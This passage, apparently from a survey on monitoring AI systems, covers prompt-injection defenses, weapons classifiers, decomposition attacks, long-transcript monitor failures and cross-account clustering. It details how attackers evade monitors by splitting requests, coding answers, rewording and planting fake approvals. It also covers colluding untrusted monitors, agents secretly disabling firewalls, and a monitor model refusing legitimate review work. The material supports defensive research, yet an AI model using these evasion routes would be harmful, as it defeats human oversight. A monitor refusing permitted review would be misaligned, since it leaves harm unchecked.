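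A monitor that did well on one task could do badly on another. In a second test, the monitor had to recognize whether an assistant was just agreeing with the user's stated opinion, which was reversed in the second run. GPT-4o mini, which had scored in the high nineties on leaks, scored 50% even with the pair of runs and the rule. GPT-4o did worse with the rule (89%) than without it (99%). A builder therefore has to test each monitor with each rule, on inputs as long as the real ones.

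In each of these pairs, the monitor compared a single value across two runs of the same request. A monitor that compares chunks of one document must also work out which of many statements to compare, so the 90% is probably optimistic for that task. No published test appears to measure how well comparing chunks catches harmful fragments that an author has scattered through a document.

### DASGuard and the origin of text

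A defense can also use provenance to choose which pieces to compare. *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) uses it to protect AI agents that read and write files over many steps. Such an agent may read an outsider's text, save part of it in a project file, and later follow it as if it were the user's instruction. Each step can look harmless by itself.

The DASGuard defense keeps a content-source graph. Each node is a piece of content, such as a user's message, a tool's output or a file, and an edge records that one piece derives from another. DASGuard also labels each node as trusted, clean or untrusted. Text from the user or the system is trusted, and a file in the agent's workspace is clean if it doesn't overlap anything DASGuard has flagged before. Everything else is untrusted.

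When the agent proposes to write a file or call a tool, DASGuard looks for passages that could act as instructions. It first applies file edits to a copy and scans only the changed passages. If the new content overlaps an earlier finding, DASGuard marks it as compromised and scans it again, so a suspicious sentence stays flagged after the agent copies it elsewhere. It also joins nearby fragments that together form one instruction, such as an action, a target and a phrase that makes the instruction permanent. It then allows, cleans or blocks the operation based on where each passage came from, where it is going and whether the user authorized it.

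Tan and colleagues tested this on 919 malicious steps from 339 multi-step attacks, with GPT-5.4 as the agent. CaMeL, the strongest of the other defenses tested, restricts which data may reach which tools.

| Defense | Attack steps that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 95.5% |
| CaMeL | 74.3% |
| DASGuard | 15.8% |
| DASGuard without findings from earlier steps | 20.1% |
| DASGuard without source labels | 92.7% |

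Attacks completed all their malicious steps in 89.1% of cases without a defense and in 5.9% with DASGuard. The source labels account for almost all of the reduction, and findings from earlier steps lowered the success rate by only about four points. This is good evidence for tracking the origin of text but much weaker evidence for joining fragments, especially since DASGuard joins only fragments that are near each other.

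DASGuard's false-positive rate was 13.0% (12 steps), compared with 1.1% (one step) for the undefended agent, on a harmless test set of only 92 steps. Tan and colleagues suggest sending doubtful cases to the user. They didn't test attackers who know how DASGuard works and adapt to it. DASGuard also trusts the user's messages, and its labels assume that dangerous text comes from an outsider, so they are little help when the user splits up a harmful goal.

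### Links that the check misses

Selective comparison fails if the program never matches the pieces that belong together. Matching is fairly easy for contradictions, because two conflicting statements about one fact usually have the same subject. *LegalWiz* (2025), which looks for contradictions in legal documents, uses a fast search to pick candidate sentence pairs instead of comparing every pair. A small model judges each candidate and passes apparent contradictions and uncertain cases to a larger model.

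Fragments that are harmful together may share no subject. "Saturday" links the boathouse booking to the birthday, but the parking notice mentions neither the day nor Ana's name, and a search for similar topics wouldn't connect parking with birthdays. An author who knows how the program forms links can word the fragments to avoid them. Selective linking is therefore easier to evade if its method leaks, in a way that reading every pair is not. Grouping related sessions has the same problem on a larger scale.

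Linking pieces by origin doesn't require a common subject, but rewording can break the links. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that compares what an agent sends out with fragments of what it has read, without using a language model. In one test, the gate blocked a request to delete mail permanently, the agent rewrote the parameters, and a later request went through. The gate also stores only 20,000 fragments and discards the oldest first. One source can add up to 512, so about 39 large sources fill the store.

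Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, try to keep the link between a source and an action when the wording changes. Their auditor, NeuroTaint, records sources in a graph that persists across sessions. When an agent takes a sensitive action, NeuroTaint checks the action for exact copies of source text, then partial copies, then similar meaning, comparing it first with the whole source and then with short sections. If nothing matches, a model judges whether the agent would have acted the same way if neutral text had replaced the source. This last test is needed because, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) emphasizes, a source can make an action unsafe by influencing it, even if none of the source's content appears in the action.

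On 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues wrote themselves, NeuroTaint found 93.5% of the real links, and 92.1% of the links it reported were real. It works on logs after the fact, so it can't stop the action. It also replaces only one source at a time, so it detects the link when an action needed two sources, but misses both sources when either would have been enough alone, because replacing one then changes nothing.

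Evidence can also get lost after the system has found it. In *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted 73 pairs of conflicting figures in collections of legal documents and asked models to report any problems. In one setup, a lead model divided the documents among workers and read only their reports. Together the workers read both figures in 68.7% of cases, but both reached the lead in only 24.4%. A revenue figure can look unremarkable to a worker that hasn't seen the conflicting one, so the worker may leave it out of its report.

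Detection depended heavily on how the documents were divided. When one worker read both figures, the team detected 34.2% of the conflicts, compared with 22.5% for a single agent on the same cases. When different workers read them, the team detected 10.0% and the single agent 18.9%. When both figures reached the lead, it flagged 72.2% of the pairs that came from one worker but only 17.1% of those that came from separate reports. The best results came from a lead that could read the documents itself and give workers overlapping assignments. None of these models was instructed to compare figures, so a dedicated check should do better. Still, the results are a strong reason to give the judge complete lists instead of summaries and to let it consult the original text.

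### False contradictions

Many pairs look inconsistent only because the judge lacks context. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built an agent that takes a fact, searches Wikipedia for passages that might contradict it, and scores how likely a contradiction is (*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*). It flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and human checkers confirmed 23 of those.

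The agent repeatedly raised false alarms because it confused people with the same name, treated rounding as disagreement, or compared statements about different years. It also mistook differences of opinion for contradictions, such as Alice believing Earth is flat and Bob believing it is round. Extraction makes such errors more likely because a short claim easily loses its date or speaker. This is another reason to keep the original sentence, its provenance, and the date the claim applies to with each entry. Semnani and colleagues also let the agent look up which of several similarly named things a passage refers to, and this improved its results.

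Some real contradictions are harmless. Li and colleagues note that their checker can't distinguish a mistake from a deliberate plot twist. A monitor has the same problem with a revised budget or a witness who changes their account, so a contradiction alone is weak evidence of harm.

Links based on copied text also produce false alarms, because ordinary work involves reusing text. Zhang and colleagues ran the AGATE gate on eleven harmless file-processing tasks, and it blocked at least one operation in six of them.

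In Xu's tests, a broader rule caught more leaks but also flagged more harmless cases. A narrow rule that compared only the requested detail flagged 0.9% of harmless cases but caught only 1.4% of leaks that appeared elsewhere in the answer. A broad rule that blocked on any difference caught 90.4% of those leaks but flagged 75.7% of harmless cases. Several narrow rules, each for a combination the operator named in advance, are likely to be more usable than one broad rule, although they miss any combination the operator didn't anticipate.

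A person can often settle a doubtful pair quickly if the check supplies both quotations and their context. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies with Semnani and colleagues' agent than with their usual tools in the same amount of time. When about half of its flags are correct, such a check is useful for choosing what a reviewer reads but would be a poor basis for automatic blocking.

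## Giving one monitor the full context

A monitor that reads the whole newsletter in one pass receives the boathouse booking, the birthday and the parking notice together. It doesn't have to store the booking from an earlier chunk and then match it with the parking notice. The newsletter has no chunk boundaries for an author to exploit, so the operator has no window length or offset to keep secret.

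An author can still exploit length, because the monitor has to find and connect the three sentences itself, and that gets harder as more text surrounds them.

### Reading the answer together with the question

Constitutional Classifiers are Anthropic's filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what its models may help with. An earlier version had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer, which in effect split the conversation in two.

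The scattered requests mentioned earlier got past the input classifier because each fragment looked harmless. Cunningham and colleagues also found that testers could get the model to phrase its answer in terms that only the prompt explained, so the answer looked innocent to the output classifier. Such tricks also make the guarded model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one trick and 49% under another. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's performance less.

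The replacement, called an exchange classifier, first reads the prompt alone. While the model writes its answer, the classifier reads each new batch of tokens together with the conversation so far. It can therefore use the prompt that set up a code to interpret the coded answer.

Scattered requests often became detectable only once the guarded model started to respond, because it had to put the fragments together to answer them. The classifier then only had to recognize the result. No model has to answer a document that people will simply read, such as the newsletter, so the monitor has to connect the three sentences itself.

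### A probe for all traffic and a classifier for the suspicious part

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better one. The cheap classifier can afford many false alarms, since each one leads to a second reading and not to a refusal. If the two classifiers cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange and the cheap one passes on a share e, the average cost is

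c₁ + e · c₂.

The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the better one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the cascade used roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the better one on everything. Total compute fell by a factor of 5.4 compared with the original exchange classifier, but updating the classifier model alone accounted for a factor of 3.

The final version replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers called activations, which it normally discards after use. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability of harm:

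pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b),

where aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w and b are learned, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, this would take about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

The system keeps a moving average of the probe's scores so that a single odd token doesn't block an answer. The probe itself therefore carries just one number from token to token, like the running scores described earlier, but the activations at each token already depend on the whole context up to that point.

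Such a probe is hard to train because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% throughout the opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to the tokens where the probe's score was highest, so the probe could rate the opening as harmless and still learn from the harmful part.

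In use, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the decision is based on a weighted average of their scores. This combination worked better than combining two separate classifiers because the probe and the classifier made less similar mistakes.

Testers tried to get past each version with strategies that would work across eight weapons-related questions. In the table, a vulnerability is serious if it produced answers to more than five of the questions and each of those answers met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

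| System | Compute (separate classifiers = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much computation as the model it guards, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers, which also refused 0.38% of real traffic.

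The gain in robustness is less certain, because the counts are small. At the rate found for the separate classifiers, 226,000 attempts would have produced about four serious vulnerabilities, so finding two could easily be luck. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, which is much harder to attribute to chance. But the exchange classifier also used a larger model to check answers than the old system, so the improvement may not come entirely from context. No tester in the bounty program found a strategy that got detailed answers to all eight questions against the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the program did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

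These tests show how hard it is to extract dangerous answers from a chatbot, but they don't measure recall on fragments scattered through a long document. Cunningham and colleagues limited exchanges to 20,000 tokens in the tests that compared probes with classifiers. A cascade also can't catch anything that its screening step lets through, so if the probe missed weak fragments, the better classifier would never receive them.

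Probes may still be useful for agents. *Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) tested open guard models on records of agents' actions. When two records differed only in the definition of the tool the agent called, the guards' verdicts were no better than chance, but a linear probe on their activations could detect the difference. Harmful content and unsafe tool use corresponded to almost unrelated directions in the activations, so a probe trained on one detects the other poorly.

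### A monitor that follows the dialogue

In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025), Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, a different group from the one behind *LongGuard*, proposed a full-context monitor for decomposition attacks. After each user message or tool result, a language model reads all the messages and results so far and estimates the probability that they serve a harmful goal. It doesn't read the agent's replies.

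Their dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains harmful agent tasks split into requests that look harmless, and people checked the results. The part on agents has 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences. Each harmful sequence has 3 to 13 requests, with a median of seven, and a label marking the request at which the goal becomes achievable.

Pramod and colleagues turned these sequences into full agent conversations and tested nine versions of the monitor's prompt on them, using the open model Gemma 4. With the simplest prompt, the monitor caught 94.4% of the harmful conversations while flagging at most 10% of harmless ones. Four versions with worked examples were unusable at that limit because they gave the highest possible score to between 10% and 31% of harmless conversations.

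Chen and colleagues reported that harmless tasks inserted between the harmful ones make the attack harder to recognize. To test this, Pramod and colleagues put an unrelated request into about half of the gaps. Recall fell by only 1 to 5 points for every monitor they tried. This is encouraging, but the agent's messages and the tool results totaled only about 1,800 tokens per conversation on average, so the monitors had little text to search.

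The same prompts failed almost completely on another threat, in which a tool result contains an outsider's instruction to the agent. Every test conversation contained such an instruction, and the monitor had to tell whether the agent obeyed it. With the simplest prompt, Gemma 4 had a 0.51 chance of ranking a harmful conversation above a harmless one, about the same as guessing. This rose to 0.85 when the monitor also received the agent's messages and had to judge the agent's latest action. The same changes raised the score of Qwen3.6, a similar-sized open model, from 0.62 to 0.99. The original version included all the requests and tool results but left out the agent's side, much as Anthropic's old input classifier left out the answer. For full context, a monitor needs everything the actors wrote and did, and its prompt needs to ask about the action it is supposed to prevent.

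### The cost of rereading

Suppose the text in the running example arrives one piece at a time, as a conversation or an agent's log does. A monitor that waits until the end reads 64 pieces. A monitor that rereads the growing history after every piece reads

1 + 2 + … + 64 = 64 × 65 / 2 = 2,080 pieces.

If a monitor rereads all the text so far each time a new 512-word chunk arrives, it reads over a million words in total for a 32,768-word text. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the total.

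| Schedule | Pieces read | Relative to one reading | Longest wait for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end | 64 | 1× | Until the end |
| After every eighth piece | 288 | 4.5× | Eight pieces |
| After every piece | 2,080 | 32.5× | One piece |

Agents that resend their whole history to a model at every turn also use more tokens each turn. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares this with a fixed budget of 4,000 tokens per turn, assuming that each turn adds 500 tokens. Resending everything takes about 6 times as many tokens over 100 turns and 13 times as many over 200. A monitor that carries a fixed-size summary avoids this growth but loses whatever the summary leaves out.

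Reusing earlier computation avoids most of the work of rereading. Language models usually process text from left to right, so their internal results for the first 63 pieces don't change when the 64th arrives. If the system stores these results, the model has to process only the new piece, and its verdict is the same as if it had reread everything. Over the whole text, it processes 64 pieces instead of 2,080. It still has to relate each new token to all the earlier ones, as it would in a single reading, but rereading would make this part of the work about 22 times as large.

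Commercial providers usually charge for stored text. At a tenth of the normal price, for example, monitoring would cost as much as 64 + 201.6 ≈ 266 full-price piece-readings, about four times the cost of one reading at the end. Exchange classifiers rely on the same kind of reuse to check an answer as the model writes it.

The savings last only while the earlier text stays exactly the same. If the system changes an instruction at the top of the transcript or edits an early message, the model must reprocess everything from that point on. Instructions that vary between checks therefore belong at the end. The stored results also take up far more memory than the text itself, which matters for an operator who monitors thousands of sessions at once.

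Storage doesn't reduce the cost of the monitor's own output. Pramod and colleagues compared four prompts with and without a request to reason step by step before giving a score. With Qwen3.6, reasoning multiplied output length by 38 to 113 and made detection slightly worse. With Gemma 4, it multiplied output length by 49 to 80 in the three cases they measured and made detection slightly better. In conversations this short, reasoning at every turn doesn't seem worth the cost.

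The monitor can read the full history just once, at the end, if the operator can still act afterwards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI has a GPT-5.4 model review its coding agents' sessions after they end and send suspicious ones to people. This can uncover a pattern of misconduct, but it can't retrieve data that an agent has already sent out. For actions that can't be undone, the monitor has to reread the history before each one takes effect, but it doesn't have to do so at the harmless steps in between.

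### Frontier models on very long transcripts

A coding agent's session can exceed 500,000 tokens. Models can accept inputs of that length, but Martin and Roger show in *Classifier Context Rot* that models monitor transcripts of that length poorly. They put 800,000 tokens of harmless coding work before transcripts in which an AI secretly takes a dangerous action, such as disabling a firewall. Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the action 2 to 30 times as often as in the original transcripts. Newer models have since replaced all three and may do better.

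*Classifier Context Rot* reports that monitors were worst at detecting attacks in the middle of a transcript. For a monitor without extended reasoning, putting 500,000 harmless tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it reduced detection to 5%. Detection fell much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning, so reasoning may be worth using on long transcripts even though it did little on short ones. Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts to keep false positives below 2% on clean transcripts but didn't measure the rate precisely, so the drop for each model is more reliable than the ranking of the models.

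Rereading the transcript at intervals improved detection, because some readings came soon after the dangerous action. The monitors could spot an obvious attack if the transcript ended right after it, which suggests that they had trouble finding attacks rather than recognizing them. A reminder after every tool call to look for harmful actions also helped them catch obvious attacks, but not subtle ones with 300,000 tokens on either side.

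Each of these attacks took up one short stretch of the transcript. Martin and Roger expect that attacks spread over the whole transcript could be even harder to detect. Frequent rereading would probably help less with those, since only the latest fragment of the attack would be recent each time the monitor reread the transcript.

The best evidence on scattered fragments is in *Paranoid Monitors* (2026), in which Yang, Muhamed and colleagues tested seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, as monitors on transcripts of an agent that pays a user's debts. In one type of violation, the agent splits a forbidden payment into several smaller ones with harmless messages in between. Each harmful transcript had a harmless version that differed only in the violation, and the monitor rated both for suspicion from 1 to 5.

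Sonnet 4.5 separated harmful transcripts from their harmless twins reasonably well when the transcripts were short. Beyond 50,000 tokens, the average difference between their ratings was close to zero. The monitor also rated harmless activity as suspicious, and in some long transcripts it rated the harmless version higher than the harmful one. Lowering the threshold can't fix this, because the scores no longer separate the two versions.

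Yang and colleagues restored much of it by having one model read the full transcript and list the relevant facts in neutral terms, and another judge only the list. For most types of violation, the difference between the twins rose above 1.5 points even in the longest transcripts. This is the extraction step from the previous section, except that the model making the list has the full context and can use later passages to identify which earlier ones matter.

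The comparison somewhat favors the method, because each type of violation had its own extraction prompt, while the ordinary monitor was told only to look for concerning behavior. Part of the gain may come from telling the model what to look for. An experiment by Xu suggests that this effect can be large, even in short transcripts. In the experiment, an assistant gave a value of the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, while nine models averaged 60.9% balanced accuracy. In a follow-up test, telling models to check whether the value was the right kind raised the average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

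With a neutral list, the judge sometimes gave split payments a low score because the list no longer conveyed what was wrong with them. But without the list, Haiku 4.5 refused to assess between 80% and 100% of these transcripts, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help launder money. A system that treats a missing score as a pass would let those transcripts through, so builders should send refusals to another monitor or a person.

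### What it takes to trust the monitor

When a single monitor reads everything, no other monitor can catch its failures. The operator therefore needs good reason to believe that the monitor isn't colluding with whoever hides the content. How hard this is to establish depends on who might be hiding it.

If a human user hides the content, the monitor normally has no reason to cooperate with the user. The main danger is that the text contains instructions aimed at the monitor, or that the user has influenced the monitor's training data. A single passage containing such instructions can affect the verdict on everything else, as it can with a monitor that carries a memory.

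If the monitored AI agent might have hidden aims, it also matters whether the monitor can be trusted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the worry at AI companies that a misaligned model could use its access to sabotage safety research. A copy of the agent makes a poor trusted monitor because it probably shares any hidden aims. A different model that learned from the agent's outputs might share them too, though this is less of a concern. Good behavior in tests is some evidence that a monitor can be trusted, but a capable model with hidden aims might recognize the tests.

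For this reason, research on AI control, which looks for safeguards that hold even if the monitored model works against them, often uses an older or weaker model as the trusted monitor. Such a model is less likely to be able to plan a deception or coordinate with the agent, but it is also likely to be worse at reading long transcripts. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, the weakest model, Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder violations even when it worked from a list of facts.

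How capable a monitor needs to be varies a lot with the task. Pramod and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. On decomposition attacks, with a prompt covering the full conversation, the smallest model scored 0.94 and the largest 0.96. On planted instructions, with a prompt about the agent's latest action, they scored 0.81 and 0.98. Specialized training can make up for size. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), frontier models found the first mistake in fewer than a third of 2,518 real agent runs, and larger ones did no better. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on labeled runs was more accurate. The agents in these runs made mistakes but weren't trying to deceive, so a small monitor might do worse against an agent that hides its actions.

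An operator can also run a weak trusted monitor and a strong untrusted one, and flag the transcript if either monitor flags it. Even if the strong monitor colludes with the agent, recall can't fall below what the trusted monitor achieves alone. The operator has to run both monitors and gets the false alarms of both. If the operator lowers the trusted monitor's sensitivity to keep the total number of flags constant, the guaranteed minimum recall also falls.

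In another arrangement, the strong model searches the long transcript and quotes suspicious passages, and the trusted monitor judges them. An ordinary program can check that every quotation occurs in the transcript, so the strong model can't invent evidence, but it can still leave out the decisive sentence. The trusted monitor should therefore also read some passages that the strong model didn't choose, such as a random sample and every action that can't be undone.

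Anthropic's probe reads the activations of the model it guards, which makes sense when the operator suspects the user. If the operator suspects the model, the probe relies on evidence that the model itself produces. To trust a probe in that case, the operator would need tests showing that the model can't keep its activations looking harmless while it does harm. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe only against people.

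## Collecting evidence across sessions and accounts

Even a full-context monitor misses Ana's party if her relatives send their three sentences to the print shop as separate orders. To detect the party, the monitor needs evidence from several sessions, and often from several accounts.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which a group that Anthropic identifies as Chinese state-sponsored used the coding agent Claude Code to target roughly 30 organizations. The group's software divided each intrusion into tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and combined the results across sessions. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping it and banning accounts.

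### Summaries of summaries

Sessions under a single account are the easiest to connect. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer, which introduced a kind of harm that exists only when actions are repeated many times. A classifier that scores one interaction at a time can't distinguish a user testing a web page from one running a click farm to defraud advertisers, because both may ask Claude to click the same button.

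*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes Anthropic's response. A model first compresses each interaction, which can be hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots, into a summary of a few hundred tokens covering what the user wanted and what happened as a result. A second step reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. If 300 interactions of 100,000 tokens each become 300-token summaries, the second step reads 90,000 tokens instead of 30 million.

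The report assigns the user to a harm tier and cites representative interactions. A human reviewer who finds the report convincing then checks the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The random sample is sensible because the model chose the citations. The model also has instructions to flag obvious harm that isn't on its list, which is how it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

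Anthropic's reviewers compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to decide whether the use was harmful. But because they judged each summary only against its own interaction, they could reasonably call a summary complete even if it left out a detail that matters only in light of another session. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on whole accounts "highly reliable" but published no recall or false-positive rate for them.

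An outside test found smaller benefits from hierarchical summarization. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had monitors watch agents carry out 52 harmful tasks, such as disabling a firewall, on an isolated computer. Monitors that read the agents' actions and reasoning typically caught 65% to 85% of the tasks. Tian and colleagues first reported that hierarchical summarization added at most 4%. In a later version with newer models, they reported gains of up to 13%, which were larger with Claude 4 Sonnet as the monitor than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

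These figures count only malicious tasks, so they don't show how many false alarms the summaries caused or prevented. Each task was also a single run by one agent, so the study didn't test the second step's main purpose, which is to find patterns of use across many sessions. It is better evidence about summarizing one long session than about detecting misuse spread over many, such as a click farm.

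### Clustering requests from different accounts

Reviewing each user separately misses a campaign that splits its work into small pieces across many accounts. Anthropic's Clio system summarizes and clusters conversations from many users to show broad patterns. Repeating this analysis for every new request would be too slow to stop an attack in progress.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) propose a faster method. An ordinary monitor gives each new request and its session a suspicion score from 0 to 1. An embedding model then converts the same text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts about similar things have similar embeddings.

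The system keeps a set of clusters of earlier requests from all users. Each cluster has a centroid, which is roughly the average embedding of its members. If eₜ is the new embedding and cⱼ is the centroid of cluster j, the system finds the closest cluster,

j* = arg maxⱼ ⟨eₜ, cⱼ⟩,

where the brackets stand for the inner product, a measure of similarity. If even the closest cluster is less similar than a set threshold, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins cluster j* and moves the centroid slightly.

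Each cluster has its own buffer of suspicious requests, sorted by score. The system calls a second language model, the cross-context monitor, when a request's own score is high but not high enough for outright refusal. It also calls the monitor when a cluster has at least k entries above a minimum score and its k highest scores add up to more than a threshold. For example, if k is 4 and the threshold is 1.8, four requests from four accounts that each score 0.5 add up to 2.0 and trigger a review. A stateless monitor that flags only scores of 0.7 or more would pass all four.

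The cross-context monitor reads the new request together with the k most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses the request. Under its instructions, similar steps in different sessions are stronger evidence than repetition within one session, and mentioning vulnerabilities or security contests is not alone a reason to refuse a request.

Comparing a request with centroids takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier session. If 100,000 sessions form 2,000 clusters, the system makes 2,000 comparisons per request instead of 100,000. Rebuilding the clusters for each request would take far more computation than either, because it grows with the square of the number of sessions.

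The method assumes that the parts of one plan resemble each other. This is plausible for an attack on a particular piece of software, since many of the requests will concern the same files and functions. It is less plausible for the print shop, where a boathouse booking, a birthday notice and a parking request would probably fall into three different clusters, none of which would look suspicious.

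### Results on simulated traffic

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues built an agent system that divides hacking exercises among agents in separate accounts. They mixed its sessions with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones, mostly from coding and web-browsing agents. The standard and stateful monitors both used GPT-4.1 mini. The researchers counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused a request.

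| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor does better throughout, and at 85% recall it wrongly refuses fewer than half as many harmless conversations. But false alarms are still a serious problem. One simulated stream had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a false-positive rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrong refusals. On a real service, the harmless share would be far larger.

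Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table doesn't show this clearly, because it gives results for the two traffic levels at different false-positive rates.

The stateful monitor also caught campaigns earlier. At the 99th percentile, attackers took 25.4 harmful steps before detection, compared with 37.2 under the standard monitor. Part of this difference comes from recall, because a missed campaign counts at its full length, and the standard monitor in this comparison caught 68.3% of campaigns while the stateful one caught 85.0%.

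About 99% of requests had a delay close to the standard monitor's. The rest took longer because the cross-context monitor had to read the collected evidence.

### What two months of red-teaming changed

Six testers then spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. They could see every suspicion score and cluster assignment, and they produced more than 100,000 attacks in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names.

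They found two weaknesses. First, the embedding model could split one attack across several neighboring clusters when vocabulary or file names changed, which delayed the review. The monitor now assigns each request to a set of related clusters and combines their evidence. Second, ambiguous requests from harmless users stayed in the buffers too long and caused false alarms, so the monitor now removes duplicates, ranks the entries and passes on only the most suspicious.

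Someone developing an ordinary jailbreak usually tries many variants. As an unexpected benefit, the clusters also collected these variants during testing, even when the person switched accounts. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More text from the same conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens.

Some testers planted fake approvals and classifier results for the cross-context monitor to read. The defense caught 528 of the 644 sessions where they did this, or 82%. Such text is more dangerous in a shared buffer than in one user's memory, because the monitor may reread it when judging other people's requests.

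The testers had full access, so these results don't depend on keeping the design secret. An operator still has some reason to keep the embedding model private, because anyone who can run it can check in advance which requests will be clustered together.

### Two worlds with the same record

Similarity is only an indirect sign that requests belong together. Sun and colleagues asked how well any monitor can do when attackers use accounts that the service can't link, then combine the answers elsewhere.

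Suppose the print shop receives the three orders from three customers it doesn't know. In one case, Ana would end up with all three printed notices and learn about the party. In the other, three unrelated families would each take home their own. The shop's records are identical in both cases, down to the wording, names and times, so any rule that uses only these records must treat the orders the same way. Accepting all three lets Ana find out in the first case, while refusing one turns away a harmless customer in the second.

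More analysis of the records can't help, because embeddings, summaries, suspicion scores and the model's own activations all come from the same requests and so are the same in both worlds. The total variation distance in Xu's bound on balanced accuracy is therefore zero. The result held even when Sun and colleagues gave their ideal defender the complete history, unlimited computation and exact knowledge of what each request would provide.

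They also calculated what protection costs. Suppose a harmful task requires several answers, and c harmless requests ask for one of the same answers. If nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request from these look-alikes, a defender who refuses it with probability r must on average refuse each look-alike with probability r too, at a cost of c × r wrong refusals. It is cheapest to guard the answer with the fewest look-alikes. Let d be that number for one task, and let D be the sum of d over all protected tasks. If the defender can afford B wrong refusals on average, then an attacker who makes one attempt at the least protected task succeeds with probability at least

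max(0, 1 − B/D).

Their experiments use 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 look-alike requests, and D is 1,998. Wrongly refusing 1% of the look-alikes, or about 114, leaves the attacker with a 94.3% chance of success. Stopping every attack requires refusing 17.5% of the look-alikes.

### When harmless users are recognizable

This calculation assumes that harmless requests come from accounts as new to the service as the attacker's. If most of them come from returning customers it recognizes, the service can refuse newcomers' first requests for a sensitive answer while turning away few harmless requests.

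To stop all single-attempt attacks, the ideal defender had to refuse about 0.8% of look-alikes with the most favorable grouping of harmless requests and 17.5% with the least favorable. Sun and colleagues also sampled random groupings between these extremes. For a simple defense that blocks newcomers and refuses 1% of look-alikes, the median attack success rate was 80%, and the middle 90% of groupings ranged from 36% to 91%. Two services with the same monitor and attackers can therefore differ greatly in security, depending on how their ordinary customers behave.

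Retries remove most of this advantage. With the most favorable grouping and the same 1% limit, attackers succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen. Refusals also help attackers learn what gets through, while the service can't tell whether it refused an attacker or a harmless customer. In separate simulations, attackers who learned from refusals had a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for those who didn't.

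### Ten policies and two limits on wrong refusals

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, including one with no defense and one with an exact map from each request to what that request provides. To count as usable, a policy could refuse at most 1% of the look-alikes and 0.5% of ordinary unrelated requests. The table shows results for attackers who had one attempt per request.

| Policy | Attack success | Look-alikes refused |
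|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% |
| Online clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% |
| Judge with a cumulative summary | 97.6% | 0.64% |
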